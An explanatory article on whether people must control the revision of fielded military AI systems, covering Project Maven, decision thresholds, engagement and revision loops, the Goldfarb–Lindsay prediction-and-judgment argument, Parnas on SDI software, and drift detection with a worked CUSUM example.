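# Human control over revising military AI: its tasks, objectives and training data

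## What it means to revise a military AI system

Military AI systems are computer programs that armed forces use to sort data, forecast events, recommend actions or steer machines. Some guide missiles, while others scan drone video or rank intelligence reports. Developers build every such system on assumptions about the enemy, the terrain, the mission and the law. A war can invalidate any of these assumptions after the system is in use, and people or software then have to change the system.

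Revision, or reconfiguration, is any deliberate change to a fielded system's data, model, objectives, limits or thresholds, or to the share of the work it does. Public debate about military AI is mostly about the decision to fire. Revision happens earlier and gets less attention, although it shapes what the person making that decision will see. Whether people must keep control of the decision to revise is an open question, and the answer may differ between parts of the process.

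### From drone video to a decision

Suppose an army unit uses unarmed drones to watch a valley road. The enemy hauls ammunition along it in six-wheeled military trucks, which share the road with buses and farm trucks. The unit has more video than its analysts can watch, so it wants a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to flag the military trucks.

The example closely resembles a real case, Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Before Maven, Allen (2017) reports, a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of the data from a single drone.

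The work starts with data, in this example thousands of still frames from drones that flew over the valley in summer. People then draw a box around each vehicle and label it "military truck" or "other". This is slow work. Maven's first training sets took more than 150,000 hand-labelled images, according to Allen, and the team wanted a million, because the images had to cover different altitudes, resolutions, viewing angles and densities of objects. The labellers don't need to be experts on the enemy. The Intercept (2019) found that Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw images to a crowdsourcing company whose workers tagged objects under guidelines that engineers kept improving. These guidelines affect what the classifier detects. For example, if they class a pickup with a machine gun bolted to its bed as "other", the classifier will tend not to flag such pickups as military trucks.

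The next step is to train the model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. For each frame *x*, the model returns a score *f(x)* between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for "military truck". Training software measures the error between this score and the human label *y*, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times across the whole set to make the average error over all the labelled pairs (*x*, *y*) as small as possible. Engineers call this supervised learning because the labels guide the fitting. The result is a statistical link between pixel patterns and the labels that people gave them in summer, in that valley. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that nine in ten such detections will be right, least of all over different ground.

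The software raises an alert when a score exceeds the decision threshold, a value that someone has to set. If the unit picks 0.8, every vehicle that scores higher gets a box on the analyst's screen. The analyst looks at the footage and confirms or dismisses the alert. A targeting officer checks the confirmed alerts against other intelligence, and a commander decides whether to strike, keep watching or do nothing. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) describes a similar plan for Maven, in which the software would make a first pass over video that had occupied three-person teams, and analysts would spend more of their time confirming its findings.

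The classifier makes predictions, filling in missing information from available data, such as whether something is a military truck. The commander uses judgment to decide what outcomes are worth and so what a prediction should lead to. The analyst does some of both.

A military AI system can perform so poorly at first that it needs revising almost as soon as it arrives. According to Lawfare, special operators in Somalia found Maven's early software useless and disconnected it. It later proved helpful at times, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

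### Three things that can change

In winter, snow covers the valley road and the enemy covers its trucks with white tarpaulins. The model's scores for the trucks fall from above 0.9 to 0.5, and the alerts stop. Engineers then revise the data and the model by collecting winter frames, having people label them, retraining the model and releasing the new version.

Maven's interface let analysts start such repairs themselves. Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, described the process in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). An analyst who saw the software mistake a palm tree for a person could press a button marked "train AI", which captured the frames before and after the error. Labellers corrected them, the developer retrained the algorithm, and the new version went back to the field in about a day. Staff at Africa Command,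 where Maven first deployed, retrained their algorithm six times in five days. Floyd was describing his own project, and his figures measure how quickly it could make revisions, not how much they improved detection.

The second kind of revision leaves the model alone and changes its objectives or limits. The commander of the invented unit expects an attack and worries more about missed trucks than about false alarms, so she lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2. Say that 1,000 vehicles use the road each day and 50 of them are military trucks. With invented but plausible error rates, the change looks like this:

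| Threshold | Alerts per day | Correct alerts | False alarms | Trucks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 188 | 48 | 140 | 2 |

The unit finds 13 more real trucks a day but also gets 130 more false alarms. The model's parameters are unchanged. The change reflects a different judgment about which mistake is worse, which no amount of drone footage could have settled. Maven's users had much the same control. Floyd described a sliding scale on which one operator might ask only for detections at 80 percent confidence or higher, while another might go down to 20 percent to catch things a human eye would miss.

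Now the analyst has 188 alerts a day and falls behind. The head of the intelligence cell makes a rule that alerts scoring above 0.95 go straight to the targeting officer, and the analyst checks only the rest. This revises the task division, the assignment of each part of a job to a person or a machine. The model and the alert threshold stay the same, but one fewer person checks the highest-scoring vehicles.

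In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue that the division of tasks should change as circumstances demand, provided that people make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values. This condition is hard to apply, because it is unclear whether confirming a truck is a moral decision or a visual check that comes before one. They point out that software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may still lead to the use of force later, which is a reason not to treat the new rule as a routine change. They also concede that distinguishing between carrying out a human decision and making one is a matter of expert judgement.

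An engineer, a commander and the head of a cell each made one of these changes, and the second change led to the third. A rule limited to retraining would have covered only the first.

### The engagement loop and the revision loop

Writers on military AI usually describe the human role in relation to "the loop", a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three usual phrases to categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human involvement.

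Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean little unless the loop is specified. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a teaching card for British defence project teams, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of the loop for the guidance. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes a similar point about cars with adaptive cruise control, whose driver is in the loop for driving but only on the loop for keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop these terms altogether. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would too, arguing that they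 falsely imply continuous human oversight of weapons that have never had it.

Dropping it is one remedy. Naming the loop is another, and for the present subject two names are enough. The engagement loop runs from a detection to a decision about force, and the person in it approves or refuses a strike. The revision loop runs from a sign that the system no longer fits its surroundings to the release of a changed system, and the person in it approves or refuses the change. Either loop can have a person where the other has none:

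| | A person approves each strike | No person approves each strike |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each revision** | The valley classifier as first described | A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, with software that only engineers can change |
| **Revisions take effect without approval** | A classifier that retrains itself every night, with a commander who still approves every strike | A weapon that picks its own targets and adjusts its own model |

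The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, since 1980. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it directly, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. Nobody approves the individual shots in that mode. If only engineers can alter the gun's software, however, people still firmly control how it is revised.

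The self-retraining classifier is the reverse case, and it is easier to overlook because a commander still approves every strike, which appears to satisfy the usual demand. Suppose one tired analyst spends a week dismissing alerts on tarpaulin-covered trucks, and the software uses each dismissal as a label. By the following week, such trucks raise no alerts. The commander cannot notice the change, because she only ever saw the trucks that the classifier flagged.

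The same click can therefore belong to both loops, closing one alert and helping to shape future ones. NGA, the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, lists more analyst feedback to models among its objectives in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, so such clicks may well become more common.

Having a person in the loop is little evidence of human control. The US Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli says the human's part is to press a button authorising the shot, in a time close to the limit of human reaction. An engineer who releases a retrained model each morning without examining it exercises just as little control over the system's revision.

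It is also possible that nobody has decided who fills this role. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and the officials' uncertainty does not mean that nobody will monitor these projects. Still, if no one monitors a fielded system, there is nobody to start revising it.

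### Three meanings of "must"

People who say that humans must control revisions can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

People who call for human control over revision may mean that machines cannot revise well, so the results are worse without a person involved. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay take a position of this type in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, arguing that military problems are too ambiguous, and reliable data too scarce, for machines to replace people. The claim that machines cannot revise well is empirical, so it could be true of changing objectives but not of retraining. Even if it is true now, it may not be in five years.

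They may instead mean that the law, or binding policy, requires a human. Even specialists disagree about what the rules contain. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) states that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, says that it intentionally omits any requirement for a human in the loop. His reading is better supported. The Department of Defense refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service interprets as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, rather than manual control of the weapon.

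That dispute is about the engagement loop. The directive is more specific about revision, and requires a system to be tested and evaluated again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover the valley classifier, which only flags trucks in video from unarmed drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition that would include software that can select targets and direct force against them without an operator. The definition may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive updated within 90 days.

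Since 8 September 2026, a newer Pentagon instruction has required people to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers code, scripts and automated tests. It is less clear whether it also covers the parameters of a retrained model.

Revising a military AI system also means that somebody has to answer for the change. Annett and Giordano observe that as systems gain autonomy, human authority shifts to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorisation, and spreads across so many people that it becomes hard to say whose act led to a given outcome. Blame can fall on a system's operators, as it did after a naval accident that DiNapoli recounts. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore,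 and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal investigators later found that the design of the ship's fairly new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to one news investigation, nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system faced any known consequences.

The case supports the demand for responsibility but also complicates it. A signature on every revision would identify who approved it, but that person might have had neither the time nor the knowledge to refuse. The signature would then only make a scapegoat of someone in an office instead of someone on the bridge.

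If automatic retraining beat the engineers in every trial the unit ran, competence would no longer be a reason for human control, at least for that step. Any legal duty would still apply until someone with the authority amended it. And if the retrained model identified an ambulance as an ammunition truck, and the analyst and the commander both believed it, it would still have to be clear who had allowed that version into the field.

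## The argument that revision needs human judgment

The most direct case for keeping people in the revision loop comes from Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist. They published an early version with Brookings in 2020. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, put more weight on data, which they treat as gaining value alongside judgment. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

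1. Machine learning makes prediction cheap.
2. Cheap prediction raises the value of the things people use with it, which are data and judgment.
3. War supplies poor data, and judgment in war is difficult and contested.
4. Once an AI system solves a problem well, the enemy changes the problem.

Conclusion: People must keep redirecting and repairing military AI systems.

In the Brookings essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay say that armed forces need human judgment to use AI in operations and also "to constantly reconfigure and repair complex AI systems themselves". They expect junior personnel to do much of this reconfiguration and repair. General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps had coined the phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose small decisions can have large political effects. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that in a force that relies on AI, the corporal must also be a talented hacker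 who can reprogram a system when something unforeseen happens.

### Cheap prediction and its complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if people use one in place of the other, and complements if they use them together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more bread and more butter. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay gives the example of cars, which replaced horse-drawn carriages but also created demand for roads, repair shops and petrol stations.

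Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to follow this pattern. Machine prediction replaces some human prediction, but it also gives people many more predictions to decide about. This is why the analyst in the valley fell behind once the lower threshold brought in more alerts.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's evidence is mostly historical. They use the American military theorist John Boyd's description of decision-making, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and match its four steps to data, prediction, judgment and action. Industrial machines took over much of the acting, and digital sensors and networks later took over much of the observing. Each change created work in other steps. Guided munitions, for example, allowed forces to be smaller, but aiming these weapons precisely required more complex command and control. AI is now taking over some of the orienting, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the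 added work to fall on deciding.

Two earlier episodes are weak evidence for a general rule. In both, human work moved to steps that machines could not yet do, and judgment would fit that pattern only as long as machines cannot exercise it either.

### One task in four cells

Goldfarb and Lindsay do not think that every military task needs people equally. For them it depends on how much relevant data a task has and how hard its judgments are. Judgment is "defined" if somebody can state in advance which action to take under which conditions. They sort tasks as follows:

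| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation risk, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming, as in intelligence and planning | Human advantage, as in strategy and command |

Automation is risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the machine will pursue the goal based on bad predictions. A weapon might fire on civilians or friendly troops. When the data are good but the goal is hard to define, software can help people sift through reports, although they must work hard to guide and audit it.

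A task can move between these cells during a war. Suppose an army uses software to plan fuel deliveries. In peacetime, it has years of records on roads, loads and consumption, and everyone agrees that the goal is to deliver on time at the lowest cost, so this is an ordinary job for automation. Then war breaks out and the enemy starts mining roads. The goal is the same, but the road records are out of date, so the software sends trucks down a route that is no longer safe. The task has moved to "automation risk", and engineers need to find new data.

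In the second month, a town on the route runs short of fuel for its hospital, and there isn't enough for both the town and the brigade. The data are still poor, and commanders and officials now disagree about what the deliveries are for, so the task falls under "human advantage". By the sixth month, thousands of convoys have produced good records of the wartime roads, but the dispute about priorities continues. The task now falls under "human-machine teaming", in which the software predicts what each plan would deliver and people choose between the plans.

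The army has had to revise the data, then the objective, then the division of work, and different people were competent to make each change. The table does little to help decide when to make these changes, because it sorts tasks that someone has already assessed. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that data may lose relevance as the environment or the mission changes, and they leave it to people to judge when and why this happens.

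The advantages in the table are comparative, so people may have the advantage in command and still command badly. Goldfarb and Lindsay mention psychological obstacles, strained alliances and poor relations between civilian and military leaders as reasons people often command badly.

Their premise about poor data still has defenders. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that adequate data for avoiding a strategic surprise is often unavailable, for reasons that include secrecy, legal limits, corrupted data and spoofing by enemy AI systems. He still expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, so he is not pessimistic about data for every military use.

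### The enemy who changes the problem

Goldfarb and Lindsay's fourth premise is that an enemy has a strong incentive to act in ways the training examples do not cover. Most commercial uses of AI do not face this problem. A bakery's customers, for example, do not change their habits to defeat its sales forecast.

Some of these moves change what the data show, as the white tarpaulins in the valley did. The enemy might also plant false examples to corrupt the next round of training. Engineers can respond with new or cleaner data.

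Enemies can also adapt in ways that make a correct prediction less useful for deciding what to do. Suppose the enemy starts carrying ammunition under the seats of ordinary buses. With enough examples, the classifier might learn to identify these buses. The commander would then have an accurate alert for a vehicle full of passengers, and better training data wouldn't help her decide how to respond. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to present more of these morally difficult targets and to attack the norms that make a use of force seem legitimate.

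The people who supply the judgment therefore become targets too. The 2022 article's abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), predicts that both data and judgment will attract attacks, and that organisations that adopt AI will become more complex as they try to cope.

### What it costs to decide in advance

People usually can't settle every judgment before a battle, so they can't write all the answers into the software and leave it alone. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) offers a mathematical model that helps to explain why.

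In the model, a decision maker faces one of many possible situations and has two options. The safe action always pays *S*. The risky action pays either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less. Prediction identifies the situation. Judgment is the work of finding out whether the risky action pays *R* or *r* in that situation, and before anyone has done this work, the chance that it pays *R* is *v*. Agrawal and colleagues assume that taking the risk without thinking is on average no better than playing safe:

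*vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* ≤ *S*

A decision maker who has done the thinking takes the risk only where it pays, so the average payoff, here called *G*, is higher:

*G* = *vR* + (1 − *v*)*S*

Thinking takes time, however. In each period the decision maker has a probability *λ* of reaching an answer, and each period of delay multiplies the payoff by *δ*, a number below 1. Adding up the chances of finishing in the first period, the second and so on gives the share of *G* that survives the delay:

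*λ̂* = *λ* + (1 − *λ*)*δλ* + (1 − *λ*)²*δ*²*λ* + … = *λ* / (1 − (1 − *λ*)*δ*)

Agrawal and colleagues then divide the situations into three groups. People have coded the right action in advance for a share *p* of cases, typically the common ones. For another share *q*, the machine identifies the situation and a person judges it on the spot. The machine cannot tell the remaining situations apart, and there the safe action is the default. The average value of the whole arrangement is:

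*V* = *pG* + *qλ̂G* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*S*

In the valley road example, the safe action is to keep watching a truck, and the risky action is to pass it straight to the targeting officer. The situations are combinations such as "lone truck on an open road" or "truck parked beside a clinic". Let *S* = 40, *R* = 100, *r* = −100 and *v* = 0.5, so *G* = 70. Let *λ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.75, so *λ̂* = 0.8 and a case judged on the spot is worth 56. If 60 percent of cases have coded answers, 30 percent go to a person and 10 percent go to the default, then *V* = 42 + 16.8 + 4 = 62.8.

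Coding the other cases in advance would raise this figure, but somebody would have to work out the right answer for each one. Six types of vehicle, five kinds of surroundings, day or night, and three levels of civilian traffic make 180 situations. At 20 minutes each, that is 60 hours of work. If the right answer also depends on which of three stages a truce has reached, there are 540 situations and 180 hours of work, much of it on situations that will never arise. A person who waits for the prediction has to think only about the situation at hand. Agrawal and colleagues compare coding cases in advance to writing contracts. Following the economist Jean Tirole, they note that the parties to a contract could foresee a rise in the price of oil but may still not think to provide for it.

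The published model does not cover coded answers that go out of date, but the example can be extended to do so. Suppose that a truce changes what the actions are worth in half of the coded cases, and that the new values have nothing to do with the old ones. The old rules now pass on trucks more or less at random, and these cases are worth 20 on average instead of 70. What happens next depends on the response:

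| Response to the truce | Average value per case |
|---|---|
| None, and the old rules keep running | 47.8 |
| The software falls back on "keep watching" in the affected cases | 53.8 |
| A person judges each affected case | 58.6 |
| People write new rules for all the affected cases | 62.8, minus the cost of writing them |

Human judgment recovers most of the loss, but the automatic fallback also recovers 6 of the 15 lost points, and nobody has to approve this revision when it happens. These figures are invented, but under the model's assumption about unconsidered risks, the fallback can never do worse than rules that have become random. It can even do better than human judgment. If only an immediate answer had any value (*δ* = 0), a case judged by a person would be worth 35, less than the 40 from continuing to watch.

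Other results in the model also qualify the argument. In its simplest version, with two possible situations, prediction and judgment are complements only when judgment is neither very slow nor very quick. If judgment is so slow that it isn't worth waiting for, prediction adds nothing. If it is so quick that a person can work through both situations beforehand, improving judgment makes prediction less valuable.

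Complexity doesn't always favour people either. Where nobody can predict the situation, the best available action may be a fixed default, which a machine can follow. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the most complex tasks may therefore be easier to automate than people commonly think. They also point out that once people exercise judgment regularly, others can study what they do and program it. Their model covers a single decision maker with no enemy, so it doesn't support the claim about adversaries.

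### Parnas and the thirty-minute war

The point about an adaptable enemy predates modern machine learning. In March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would have needed software to track incoming missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to them. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years working on real-time software for military aircraft, sat on the programme's panel on computing for battle management. He resigned in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays he submitted with his resignation letter.

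He argued that nobody can write fire-control software without making assumptions about the characteristics of enemy weapons and targets. Programmers use these assumptions to choose recognition algorithms, sensor sampling rates and noise filters. If the enemy can change some of these characteristics on the day of battle, the software is likely to contain "subtle but fatal errors". He also argued that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed.

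Parnas knew that other military software also had errors, but people could fix it while it was in use. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships, and they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He thought software became reliable only through such changes. Lindsay quotes him as saying that a missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for them. Lindsay describes field repair as the human complement that full automation removes.

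Some computer scientists thought this too pessimistic. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. But Parnas argued in his essay on verification that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that nobody had the information to write a specification they could trust for missile defence. He dismissed automatic programming for the same reason.

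This objection applies only partly to machine learning. Nobody has to write down what a truck looks like if the software can learn it from examples, and new examples can replace a new specification. But when the enemy first changes its equipment, there may be no examples of it yet, and people still have to choose the labels.

Parnas's objection supports the need for revision more strongly than the need for a human to do it. In 1985 only people could repair software, so he had no reason to separate the two. He also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. If none could, having a person approve the software's changes would not have made the system work. He argued against relying on software that people could neither test realistically nor fix in time. Applied to present systems, his argument would limit where armed forces use them as well as who may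 change them.

### Johnson on command

James Johnson extends similar reasoning to military command in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), and is more explicit about revision than Goldfarb and Lindsay. He writes that human intervention is critical in deciding when and how to change an algorithm's configuration, which includes its tasks, the division of labour and its training data.

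Johnson bases his argument on a broader reading of Boyd's loop than that of Goldfarb and Lindsay, who equate orienting with prediction. He argues that for Boyd, orienting also included experience, culture and the ability to make sense of new circumstances, and that it shaped what people observed. A person faced with something strange can look for the best explanation and so may realise that the situation has changed, while an algorithm trained on a fixed set of examples may keep optimising a goal that no longer fits.

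One of Johnson's examples shows how much judgment can go into a system that looks technical. NATO's Supreme Allied Command Transformation was working with a team at Johns Hopkins University on a "digital triage assistant", which would use injury data and casualty scores to help decide whom to treat first. If a bomb wounded both soldiers and civilians, the software would need to rank them against each other. Johnson asks whether civilians would get lower priority even when they were badly hurt, and whether soldiers would defer to the algorithm even when what they saw suggested otherwise. A later change to the scores might alter who is treated first, even if it looked like routine maintenance.

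Johnson's argument is mainly theoretical. He draws on Boyd and on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and does not test whether people are better than software at reconfiguring a system. He also cites Goldfarb and Lindsay, so his work and theirs are not fully independent support for the same conclusion.

Some of his material even counts against relying on people. He says that tactical leaders will have to judge in real time whether, why and how far to recalibrate their AI systems, but doubts that they will cope. People under stress and time pressure tend to defer to machines (automation bias). Leaders in a hurry may also make unauthorised changes that conflict with the rest of the force or with the aims of political leaders. If three companies each adjusted the valley classifier to suit their own stretch of road, their brigade could no longer compare their reports. Humans would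 have made all three revisions, but without the authority or the wider view to make them.

In a shorter essay for the European Leadership Network, Johnson warns that automating the decision loop would make AI a de facto strategic actor. That worry applies most clearly to software that could change its own objectives, and much less to software that corrects an estimate of fuel consumption.

### Some revisions or every revision

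Goldfarb, Lindsay, Parnas and Johnson together give good reasons to want human judgment somewhere in the revision process. Those reasons do not show that a person must approve every revision, and Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning suggests that this is unnecessary.

A revision is itself a task, so by Goldfarb and Lindsay's criteria it is suited to automation when there is good data on whether the change works and somebody has settled what the change is for. In the fuel example, every delivery shows how much a unit used, so the software could correct its consumption estimates each night and check them against the next day's figures. Requiring an officer to approve each correction would add little except delay. But suppose someone proposes that the valley classifier should label every pickup near a checkpoint as a military vehicle. By the same criteria, people should make that decision, because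 there are few past cases to test the idea on and civilians would suffer from the mistakes.

The Brookings essay also accepts that one judgment can cover many situations if people can specify it in advance. The same could be true of revisions. A commander might pre-approve a range of changes, such as nightly corrections of up to 5 percent to the consumption estimates, and require a fresh decision for anything larger. Her judgment would still govern the corrections, although she would not see each one. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat it as an open question who makes the judgments behind a given AI system, and when.

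An enemy who learned of this arrangement could feed in false data to push the estimate up by 5 percent every night, which would almost double it after 14 nights. Asking an officer to approve each step might not help, because each step would look harmless. A limit on the total change, or a weekly comparison with the original estimate, would be more likely to expose the manipulation.

The same enemy is also a reason to revise quickly. If the trucks get new camouflage every week and approval takes a month, the unit will always be using a classifier built for last month's camouflage. Human approval is worth the delay only if the person is likely to catch errors that would do more harm than the delay.

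Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves describe other drawbacks of approval. Spreading judgment across an organisation can dilute responsibility, and it gives more people a veto, which can lead to second-guessing and paralysis. A rule that sent every small correction through several offices would risk both problems.

Someone could still argue that humans should approve every revision because people cannot reliably tell routine changes from serious ones beforehand. The triage scores show how hard this can be. A blanket rule might then be safer than a sensible distinction that people often apply wrongly. That depends on how often people would misclassify changes, and on how carefully they would examine each one if they had to examine them all. Neither can be estimated from the economics of prediction.

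### Premises that could lapse

Much of this argument describes what machines, people and enemies can do, so it could stop being true.

In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that nearly every impressive achievement of AI had been a triumph of prediction. A language model that drafts a plan or repairs a program is still predicting text in the statistical sense, but that description no longer shows which jobs are left for people.

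Agrawal and colleagues openly assume that only humans can exercise judgment, on the grounds that, beyond rudimentary experiments, there was no way at the time for an AI to work out what people value. That defence is weaker now that developers train language models on people's ratings of rival answers, which is a crude way to estimate preferences from data. Lindsay also left the question open in a Georgia Tech article about the 2022 paper, asking when judgment will be automated, or whether parts of it cannot be.

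The shortage of data varies between wars and from month to month. In the fuel example, the shortage was severe after the first attacks and had largely ended by the sixth month. It would return if the enemy adapted, so data will probably be scarcest just after a change, when revision is most needed. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the claim that war always supplies poor data.

The premise about the enemy is the least likely to stop being true, because the enemy has an incentive to evade a successful system for as long as the conflict lasts. But an enemy can adapt only so far. It can repaint its trucks overnight, for example, but may have only one road for moving heavy ammunition.

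The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from "somebody must repair the system" to "people must repair it". That step held in 1985 because no machine could do the work, but it may no longer hold for every kind of revision.

Even if machines improved, the question of who has the right to choose the objective would remain. A model trained on all of a general's past decisions might correctly predict that he would send the last of the fuel to his brigade and none to the hospital. But the general would not have made that decision, and the people in the hospital could reasonably ask who had.

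## Noticing that the environment has changed

A revision starts when a person or a program detects that a system no longer fits its surroundings. In the valley, this could be an analyst who wonders why the alerts have stopped, or a drift detector, which is software that compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. A drift detector can't react to changes that don't show up in its data, including many that matter in war.

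### Three kinds of shift

Let *X* be an input, such as a drone frame of a vehicle, and *Y* its true label, with *Y* = 1 for a military vehicle and *Y* = 0 for a civilian one. The joint distribution *P(X, Y)* gives the probability of each combination. It can be split in two ways, where the bar means "given":

*P(X, Y)* = *P(Y | X)* *P(X)* = *P(X | Y)* *P(Y)*

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes three types of shift:

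- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. *P(X)* changes and *P(Y | X)* does not. Snow makes the frames look different, but a given frame would still get the same label.
- Prior probability shift is a change in base rates. *P(Y)* changes and *P(X | Y)* does not. The enemy sends fewer trucks, but they look the same as before.
- Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in the link between input and label. The enemy takes over ordinary buses to carry ammunition, so a frame that used to show a civilian vehicle now shows a military one.

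*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in *P(X, Y)*. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) reserves "real concept drift" for a change in *P(Y | X)*. This section uses the narrower sense.

The repair depends on the type of change. If the inputs have changed, the training data needs new frames. If the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, the data needs new labels. A change in the base rate may not require any change to the model.

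### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. If *π* is the share of vehicles that are military, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is:

0.9*π* / (0.9*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*))

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 vehicles on the road each day are military. The classifier flags 180 of them and 40 civilian vehicles, so 82 percent of its flags are right. Then the enemy moves most of its transport to another road, and only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military. The classifier flags 18 of them and 49 civilian vehicles, so 27 percent of its flags are right. The classifier has not changed and still distinguishes military from civilian vehicles as well as before.

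Whether a monitor would detect this depends on what it measures. Many monitors track the error rate, the share of all vehicles that the model gets wrong. Here it falls from 6.0 to 5.1 percent because there are fewer military vehicles to miss, so the classifier appears to have improved. If the enemy came back, the error rate would rise again and might set off an alarm, even though the flags would be more trustworthy than before.

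Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring recall (the share of military vehicles caught) and specificity (the share of civilian vehicles correctly left unflagged), because neither depends on the base rate. On synthetic data and four real datasets, they found that a detector monitoring these measures raised no extra false alarms when only the base rate changed, unlike detectors that monitor the error rate. That would spare engineers unnecessary retraining. But the targeting officer would get no warning that she can now trust about one flag in four, down from four in five. She needs a second monitor that tracks precision or the base rate.

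The easiest number to monitor is the count of flags, which requires no true labels. It falls from 220 a day to 67. Unfortunately, the count would fall just as far if the enemy kept using the road and disguised its vehicles so well that the classifier caught only 27 of the 200:

| Per 1,000 vehicles | Usual traffic | Enemy leaves | Enemy disguises its vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 200 | 20 | 200 |
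| Correct flags | 180 | 18 | 27 |
| False flags | 40 | 49 | 40 |
| Total flags | 220 | 67 | 67 |
| Military vehicles missed | 20 | 2 | 173 |

An analyst could settle the question by checking just 50 of the 933 unflagged vehicles, picked at random. She should find about nine military vehicles if the enemy is using disguise, and most likely none if the enemy has left. This assumes that she can recognize disguised vehicles that the classifier misses.

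### How a detector adds up small changes

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") is a standard detector from industrial quality control. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) uses methods from the same field to look for drift before true labels are available.

To watch for a fall in the number of flags, CUSUM needs the usual daily average *m*, an allowance *k* for dips too small to matter, and an alarm limit *h*. Each day it reads the new count *x*ₜ and updates a running sum *S*ₜ, which starts at zero:

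*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *m* − *k* − *x*ₜ)

If *m* = 220 and *k* = 7, a count below 213 raises the sum and a count above 213 lowers it. The sum can't go below zero, so a run of busy days can't offset a later fall. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds *h*, which is 56 here.

| Day | Flags | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | −12 | 0 |
| 2 | 210 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 204 | 9 | 12 |
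| 4 | 216 | −3 | 9 |
| 5 | 198 | 15 | 24 |
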